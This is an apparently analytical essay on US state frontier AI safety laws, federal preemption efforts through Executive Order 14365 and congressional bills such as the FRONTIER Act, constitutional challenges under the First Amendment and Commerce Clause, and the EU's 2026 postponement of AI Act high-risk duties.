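SB 53's findings state that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice. This finding helps California because it suggests that the duty to publish them is not very burdensome, and that companies can describe their approach to catastrophic risk without adopting the state's opinions. It also supports treating frameworks as commercial speech, since companies presumably publish them partly to reassure customers and investors.

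A challenger can also use voluntary publication against the state. The First Amendment protects the choice of whether to speak, so a company that publishes a framework voluntarily can still object to being ordered to do so. If the court applies strict scrutiny, voluntary publication also looks like a less restrictive alternative, as voluntary reporting did in the climate case. California can respond with the same finding, that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. It would need evidence for this in court, such as a comparison of what different companies left out before 2026.

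A company that publishes its safety framework voluntarily can abandon it the week before a release without explaining why. Under SB 53, it has to follow the framework or publish a changed version with a justification. The duty to follow the framework would be easier to defend in court than the publication rule because it regulates conduct. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so even if a judge blocked the public risk summaries, that duty, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections could probably continue.

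## The federal executive's challenge and the Commerce Clause

Developers do not appear to have sued over the frontier safety laws, but the federal government has been preparing to challenge state AI laws since December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Earlier that year, Congress had declined to override those laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. It also accuses some states of making companies build ideological bias into their models and of regulating conduct beyond their borders.

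The complaint about bias reappeared in the Justice Department's equal protection claim against Colorado. The complaints about fifty sets of rules and about state laws reaching beyond state borders are arguments under the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce.

### What Trump ordered

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
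| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce's telecommunications agency, NTIA | Bar the listed states from part of the remaining federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider making other grants depend on a state having no such law, or agreeing not to enforce it | None |
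| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

Commerce's list must include any law that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so California's SB 53 and AB 2013 are obvious candidates. Trump also asked advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill must not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, but that limit doesn't apply to the Task Force, which may still sue over a child safety law.

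### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

State law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A federal regulation can also displace it, but only if Congress authorized the agency to issue that regulation. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so if Trump had simply declared SB 53 void, California could still have penalized developers that stopped filing reports, and the declaration would have given them no defense.

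Trump therefore relied on lawsuits, grants and agency proceedings, which are subject to the same limit. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that the Justice Department cannot create preemption by suing, because preemption has to start with action by Congress. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the department has few statutes to cite. It can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution, as any regulated company can. A president can also revoke the order, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

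### What the agencies had done by late 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, in an internal memo described by the law firm Baker Botts. It had filed no lawsuits by the March deadlines, in part because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify the targets first, according to Baker Botts. The Justice Department has instead supported xAI in two cases that the company started.

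In Colorado the department became a party to the lawsuit and argued that the Act violated equal protection. Cooper and colleagues point out that its complaint did not mention the Act's effects on other states. Its press statement did not mention the Task Force. The department may have chosen this argument partly for practical reasons, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private lawsuits over equal protection.

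On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, which gives the federal government's views without making it a party. The department argued that the ban reaches further than federal law but took no side on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. It also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry, as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports. Neither point shows that Minnesota broke the law. States can usually be stricter than Congress unless Congress forbids it, as many are with the minimum wage.

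In November the Justice Department set up another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

**The Commerce list.** Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce had missed its March deadline for the list, which was still unpublished in June (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline depends on the list.

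In 2021 Congress created a $42 billion program to connect homes that lack fast internet. NTIA, which runs it, expects about $21 billion to remain after paying for the networks in states' approved plans. Under the order, listed states lose access to "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills.

NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said "no final decision" had been made when asked about this condition at a House hearing on June 30, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency put some of the money into another round of construction and postponed guidance on the rest. That guidance will have to name the states that lose funding over AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. The steps of the new round could take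 about nine months, based on figures in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

The condition would also be open to challenge. Representative Doris Matsui of California objected at the hearing that Congress had not made broadband money depend on a state's AI laws. The Supreme Court's leading case on such conditions, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), let the federal government withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress had written that condition itself, and it concerned safe travel, one of the purposes of building highways. Trump anticipated this difficulty, and his order requires NTIA to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects. Still, it is hard to see how a duty to report AI incidents would hinder those projects.

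The threat has not obviously deterred states. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July, shortly after Roll Call listed it and California as the two states still waiting for approval of their broadband plans. California accepted its money in November but disputed the conditions attached. It still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. A state could likewise accept funding while disputing an AI condition.

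On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC proposed a policy statement and invited comments until July 31. The agency argues that a company that secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers, and that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws even though the FTC Act does not expressly do so. In its announcement, the FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Colorado had enacted a replacement seven weeks earlier.

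*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) explains why the preemption argument is weak. Suppose Colorado had made a company adjust its model's outputs to avoid discrimination. The company could comply with both state and federal law by making the change and telling its customers, because then nobody would be deceived. The FTC would have to argue that Colorado was obstructing the purposes of the federal statute. Courts have narrowed that doctrine, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty advised Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, but this argument does not depend on party. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

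### Discrimination and the Pike test

Judges developed the dormant Commerce Clause mainly to stop states from protecting local businesses against competitors elsewhere, so a law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down rules in Michigan and New York that let local wineries ship to customers on easier terms than out-of-state wineries. A state can save a discriminatory law only by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose that a less discriminatory law would not. Maine met this test in 1986 with a ban on importing live baitfish, because it had no good way to inspect them for parasites.

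An AI law that exempted developers with headquarters in the state would fail this test. The frontier laws instead cover developers based on computing power and revenue, wherever the company is based. It would not matter if every covered developer were in California. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though all the producers were from other states.

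Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face an easier test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would identify the fruit as Arizona-grown. The company already packed them 31 miles away in California, and would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000 to comply. The Court ruled for the company. Under *Pike*, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Judges also consider whether the state could have achieved the same benefits with less effect on other states.

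### Laws with effects in other states

Companies have also argued that a state law is invalid if in practice it controls what people do outside the state. This is the extraterritoriality argument, and *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) is the best-known case applying it to the internet.

New York had made it a crime to send minors sexual material harmful to them over a computer network. Judge Loretta Preska granted a preliminary injunction, partly because someone in California who put a picture online could not keep New Yorkers from seeing it, and so would have had to follow New York's law everywhere to be safe. Preska also found that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, and that the internet, like the railroads, needed consistent national rules.

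The Harvard Law Review essay argues that *Pataki* rested on a fact that is no longer true, since websites can now usually tell which state a visitor is in. This answers the point about the Californian well, but it is a weaker answer to Preska's call for national rules, which depends less on technology and is close to Trump's own argument.

The Supreme Court made both arguments harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so the law affected farmers in states like Iowa and North Carolina. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state farmers, but they asked the Court for an almost automatic rule against state laws that control commerce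 in other states.

All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that in the older cases the producers relied on, states had tried to help their own consumers or businesses at the expense of others. One case concerned a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighboring states. Gorsuch added that many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere.

The producers lost by five votes to four. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* balancing test for laws that do not discriminate. Five thought the producers had plausibly described a serious burden, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better. An AI developer might persuade Barrett that its case is different, because courts are more used to weighing public safety. But a state defending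 a law meant to prevent mass deaths would also have a stronger benefit to weigh against the burden.

### A state that requires incident reports

Suppose an Oregon law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within five days. It applies to every developer that has more than $500 million in revenue and offers a frontier model to Oregon residents. A developer in San Francisco sues.

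The developer's discrimination argument would fail because a Portland company of the same size would have the same duty. Its extraterritoriality argument would fail too. Even if an incident happened on a server in Virginia, the developer would owe the report because it does business with Oregonians, and it could avoid the duty by no longer doing business in the state. The pork producers were in a similar position, and their burden was greater because they had to rebuild barns.

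The remaining question is the law's burden under *Pike*. If each report takes 30 hours of staff time and the developer has four incidents a year, complying with Oregon's law would take 120 hours a year. If every state passed the same law, the total would be 6,000 hours, or about three full-time employees, and probably less because most of the reports would be copies. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that. Oregon's deadline also doesn't conflict with California's 15-day deadline or New York's 72-hour deadline, since a developer that reports everywhere within 72 hours meets all three.

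In return, Oregon might learn that a model had helped someone break into hospital computers, in time to warn its own hospitals. The developer's best argument is that Oregon could get the same warning by accepting a copy of the report filed in California. A judge might prefer that approach, but Oregon would still win because the extra cost of its version is nowhere near "clearly excessive".

### A state that regulates training elsewhere

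Suppose Oregon requires an outside audit before anyone trains a large model, even one that Oregonians will never use. A Texas company trains a model on computers in Texas and sells it only to Texas hospitals. If the company sued, Oregon would probably lose, even after *Ross*.

The nearest precedent is *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). An Illinois law let the state block offers to buy out a company's shareholders, even if none of them lived in Illinois. The Supreme Court struck the law down under *Pike*, and four justices also thought it directly regulated transactions outside the state. In *Ross*, Gorsuch distinguished California's pork law from the Illinois law, which had reached people with no connection to Illinois.

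Oregon could answer that a dangerous model from Texas could help someone make a biological weapon that kills people in Portland. The concern is reasonable, but the same argument would allow any state to regulate every risky laboratory and chemical plant in the country. States have other remedies for harm that crosses borders. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court that it was entitled to stop fumes from two copper smelters in Tennessee. It won by suing the companies, not by writing rules for Tennessee factories.

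A law on how companies train models that they do sell in the state is a harder case. *Ross* favors the state, because it let California restrict pork sales based on how farmers in Iowa had raised the pigs. It is also uncertain whether states can impose duties on models that a company uses only internally. California can defend its duties because several leading developers are based there. A state with no developers would have to argue that a company's sale of one model to its residents lets the state ask about another model that they cannot use.

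### One model and fifty sets of rules

The best case for the administration's theory begins with the cost of training. A developer can change what a chatbot says in one state, but it cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. If Illinois required a kind of training data that Florida banned, no single model could comply with both laws. Even without a direct conflict, the strictest state would in effect decide how developers train models for everyone else, and voters in other states could not vote its legislators out.

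*Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) is a precedent for this argument. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing between them had to stop and change its mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law although it treated local and out-of-state trucks alike. A developer could argue that a model serving the whole country is more like the trucks in *Bibb* than the pork in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023).

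The theory's main weakness is that state AI laws mostly do not conflict in this way. Texas bans only intentional discrimination by AI. Colorado's 2024 Act also covered unintentional discrimination, but Texas did not forbid companies to prevent it, so a company could have followed Colorado's stricter rule in both states. Developers can provide reports, labels and notices to rejected applicants without retraining a model. A state can also usually enforce a ban on a particular feature within its borders. Ticong reported that Grok had changed in Minnesota within about a month of the state's nudification ban taking effect.

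The Harvard Law Review essay goes further, arguing that existing state AI laws probably don't come close to violating the Commerce Clause. It relies partly on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 ruling on age checks for pornography, to show that the Supreme Court now recognizes how much the internet has changed. But that ruling was about the First Amendment, and age checks are much easier to apply state by state than rules about AI training. The essay is more persuasive on *Ross*, which makes it very hard to argue that differences among state laws are unconstitutional in themselves. The administration may also have trouble winning over the justices it would normally count on, since Justice Clarence Thomas has long argued that the dormant Commerce Clause has no basis in the Constitution.

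Judges have had little chance to apply the Commerce Clause to state AI laws. xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 Act under the clause, but the parties paused the lawsuit in April 2026 before a judge had considered that claim. The rulings on California's deepfake and training-data laws, and on New York's price labels, were based on other grounds. A company that brings the claim again will need evidence of a real burden, such as testimony from its engineers that they cannot follow one state's rule without changing the model for the whole country. xAI would also have to explain why it could change Grok for Minnesota but not for the state whose law it was challenging.

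## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress, unlike the president, can displace state AI laws by passing a statute. States would then have to stop enforcing them, and nobody would need to prove that the laws burden interstate commerce or compel speech. Republican leaders tried this twice in 2025 and failed. The main bills of 2026 include federal safety rules in exchange for the override, and none had become law by early December.

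### How a federal law displaces a state law

Preemption takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress states in the law itself which state laws it overrides. For example, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrides any state law that "expressly regulates" marketing email, except laws against deceptive messages.

In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that judges infer it left no room for the states. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, a state cannot set its own radiation safety standards for a nuclear reactor.

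Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so the Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to add a stronger warning.

A federal standard can also be a floor, which states may go beyond, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Clean Air Act contains both. It lets states set tougher limits on factory pollution than the federal ones, an approach that the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, offers as a model. But it generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, though California can apply for an exception.

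### The moratorium and the defense bill

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws with criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

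Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the moratorium into a funding condition, so that states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get money from a new $500 million broadband fund. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, since Cruz voted for removal once it had clearly lost.

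That November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) criticized the rushed attempt before they had published the text. States run by both parties opposed it. In *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025), James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that removing state rules without a meaningful federal replacement was politically impossible. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws about a week later.

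### The bills of 2026

The White House published its legislative framework for a single national standard in March 2026. It had no legal force, and Republicans disagreed about preempting state laws. According to Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, from the think tank Third Way, this was their biggest internal divide on technology because several Republican-led states had passed their own rules and their governors were defending them.

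The first detailed compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports much like those in California's SB 53, and would have a federal agency license the auditors who check developers' precautions. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

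The drafters may have meant to displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the wording goes further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that the phrase "specifically regulating" has no precedent in federal law and that judges would probably ask what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court did so in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too sick to walk. The Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

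The draft also defines development broadly, to include fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. Bullock thinks that, read this way, the draft would almost certainly override California's training-data law, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, and Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about laws protecting children from harmful chatbots, such as Idaho's. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with minors would probably survive if companies could comply by adding a filter to the finished product. If they had to retrain the model, a judge could treat the law as a rule about development.

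Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before formally introducing a bill. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosing how a developer handles catastrophic risk
- audits and other outside assessments of that risk
- reports to government about safety incidents

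The bill expressly leaves states free to apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. The three areas concern catastrophic risk and safety incidents, so they probably don't cover the training-data law or Colorado's law. But the override has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

California might argue that the duties in SB 53 are not "new" because they were already in force. That reading would leave the three frontier laws in place, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' aim of a "uniform national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

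The clause also omits duties of care and bans on dangerous releases. If New York restored the ban on risky releases that Governor Hochul took out of the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act would not clearly override it. A developer might argue that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would clearly override a state requirement to get an outside body's approval before release, because the clause on audits covers it.

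The bill is stronger than SB 53 on incident reporting because developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue over some violations, though a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A federal duty of care would restore the central idea of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

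### The leaked Anthropic bill

In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating to congressional offices.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the bill's override mostly resembled the one in the FRONTIER Act. The bill displaced the three states' frontier laws and spared laws on child safety, but it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now.

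Critics objected to the federal rules the bill offered in exchange for overriding state laws. Evaluators would need no license, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department also could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so once the state laws were gone, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

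Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said that the draft protected whistleblower laws and states' common law on liability, and that any ambiguity in it favored the states. But he agreed to rewrite the override to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought the answer inadequate because the bill was far from the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino named as the condition for any override.

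Calvin and Cimino could both be right about the states' powers. A law can let victims collect damages after a disaster and still prevent a state judge from taking the model off the market beforehand. Cimino compared the proposal to the Atomic Energy Act and to the federal rules on high-risk medical devices, which have very different effects on lawsuits. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium seek punitive damages under state law, even though states cannot regulate nuclear safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims about its design. Anthropic's draft, as Cimino describes it, is closer to the Atomic Energy Act.

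Anthropic moved further in December, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the override had been too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that reprints his December 7 post in translation. He wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, not a ceiling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he also said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. "Mainly" still leaves room for ceilings on some subjects, and in October Cimino had named public disclosure of testing and incident reporting as suitable for common federal standards.

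### What each proposal would remove

The table applies the four proposals to state laws. The entries for the Great American AI Act draft largely follow Bullock's analysis, and those for Anthropic's October text rely on the accounts by Hashim and Cimino. No court has interpreted the wording of any of the proposals.

| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
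|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier disclosure laws | Paused for ten years | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Displaced |
| California's training-data summaries | Paused | Displaced | Probably spared | Probably spared |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Paused | Displaced | Spared | Probably spared |
| Chatbot rules to protect children | Paused, unless criminal | Uncertain | Spared | Spared |
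| A ban on releasing dangerous models | Paused, unless criminal | Probably displaced | Probably spared | Displaced |
| General consumer protection law | Spared | Spared | Spared | Probably spared |
| Negligence suits for damages | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |

Federal disclosure duties would face the same First Amendment limits as state ones. If a court struck down the federal duty to publish safety frameworks but left the override of state laws in place, developers would have no such duty under either federal or state law. Judges would again have to decide severability by asking whether Congress would have displaced the state laws without replacing them.

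### The case for one standard and the case for state laws

Supporters of a single national standard include the FRONTIER Act's sponsors from both parties. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill's uniform rules with "a fifty-state patchwork". The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier have long argued that no single state should decide AI policy for the country, as the titles listed in Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* show. Their worry, like the Commerce Clause argument, is more reasonable for rules on training than for requirements to publish reports or undergo audits.

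Bullock argues for federal law on different grounds, that states lack capacity. Illinois requires audits, but developers will pay their own auditors, and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least demanding. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in little detail, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks. This is a strong argument for a federal law, but Congress could set those minimum standards and leave the state laws in place.

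Developers would gain less from a federal floor, so its political prospects are poor. Cimino noted that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing a bill that constrains neither state nor federal regulation.

Defenders of state laws worry most that an override would block laws states have not yet written. Bullock regards California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as foundations for tougher ones, and states have passed AI legislation much more easily than Congress has. An override could lock in the rules of 2026 while the technology becomes more dangerous. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework proposed by the time he wrote, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. House Democrats' AI commission also opposed it, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

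Past practice supports a narrow override. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that, with earlier technologies, Congress has rarely displaced state law across a whole policy area, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. By its account, differences among state laws do not normally justify preemption unless the industry also forms a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. It suggests that the best time to act is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. Frontier models form a national market, but state laws about them mostly overlap without conflicting. By these criteria, the FRONTIER Act's narrow clause is easier to justify than the 2025 moratorium, though Congress may still be acting early.

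### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the result will not end the patchwork of state laws, but it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In December 2025, several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom, a left-leaning outlet, that they would make a national AI standard a first-year priority if they won the House.

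The outgoing Congress can still pass bills until January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act and other pending bills will die if Congress has not passed them by then, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new majorities do not need the president's agreement to keep a bare moratorium on state AI laws out of the budget and defense bills, hold hearings or issue subpoenas. A federal standard, whether or not it allows stricter state laws, needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In the Senate it would also normally need 60 votes, and so some Republican support.

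Trump and the Democrats each have something to trade. Trump wants Congress to displace state laws, and Democrats want enforceable safety duties, which he would have to sign into law. If they cannot agree, the state laws remain in force, so defenders of those laws can wait. Delay is a bigger problem for advocates of stronger federal powers, because only Congress can give the Commerce Department clear statutory power to stop a dangerous model.

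## The European Union's postponement of its AI Act

The European Union amended its AI Act in eight months, while the US Congress failed to pass any law overriding state AI rules. The amendment postponed the Act's most demanding duties before they took effect, and no court had ruled against them.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree on the text. Amendments go through the same procedure.

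### A law that starts in stages

The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It has separate rules for chatbots, AI-made content and general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The heaviest duties fall on two groups of "high-risk" systems:

- **Listed uses**, such as hiring, grading exams, credit scoring, policing and border control.
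- **Regulated products**, where AI is a safety component of something like a medical device or an elevator that already needs an outside safety check, or is itself such a product.

Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and security. Legislators gave each part of the Act its own start date.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the 2026 amendments |
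|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 | In force; two bans added from December 2, 2026 |
| Teaching staff about AI ("AI literacy") | February 2, 2025 | In force, but weaker |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale; unchanged for new ones |
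| High-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### Why the high-risk duties waited for standards

The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, a supplier of résumé-screening software must make it log events automatically, but the Act does not say exactly which events or in how much detail. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply such details in what lawyers call harmonised standards. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the matching duty. A company may instead interpret the Act for itself, but a regulator may disagree and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

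The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under an emergency measure that followed, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies could skip the final vote on a draft that did well in public consultation and deal with comments in the next version. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, took effect only on October 14, 2026, three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month.

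Many member states were also slow to name the regulators who would enforce the Act and to set up the system for certifying products. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by February 2026 but were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, the original plan was to start the high-risk duties only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available. The duties would then apply after six months for listed uses and twelve months for products, but no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

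In March 2026 the Parliament turned those outer limits into fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. The Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The text entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties on high-risk uses would have started.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened several duties:

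- **AI literacy.** Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. Before, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it as far as they could. The Commission had wanted to drop the companies' duty entirely.
- **Registration.** A supplier that decides its system falls under an exemption for listed uses must still enter it in a public database, but no longer has to summarize its reasons there. The Commission had wanted to abolish these entries.
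- **Machinery.** AI in machines such as factory robots moves out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.
- **Safety components.** AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.
- **Mid-sized companies.** Firms slightly too big to count as small businesses get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

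The delay will also have an effect after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements, whereas under the original timetable the tool would have had to comply from the start. Because software changes often, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

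Unlike most opponents of the Omnibus, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. The requirements for listed uses are indeed nearly the same as before, but exempting another 16 months of products is a substantial concession, and so is the new treatment of machinery.

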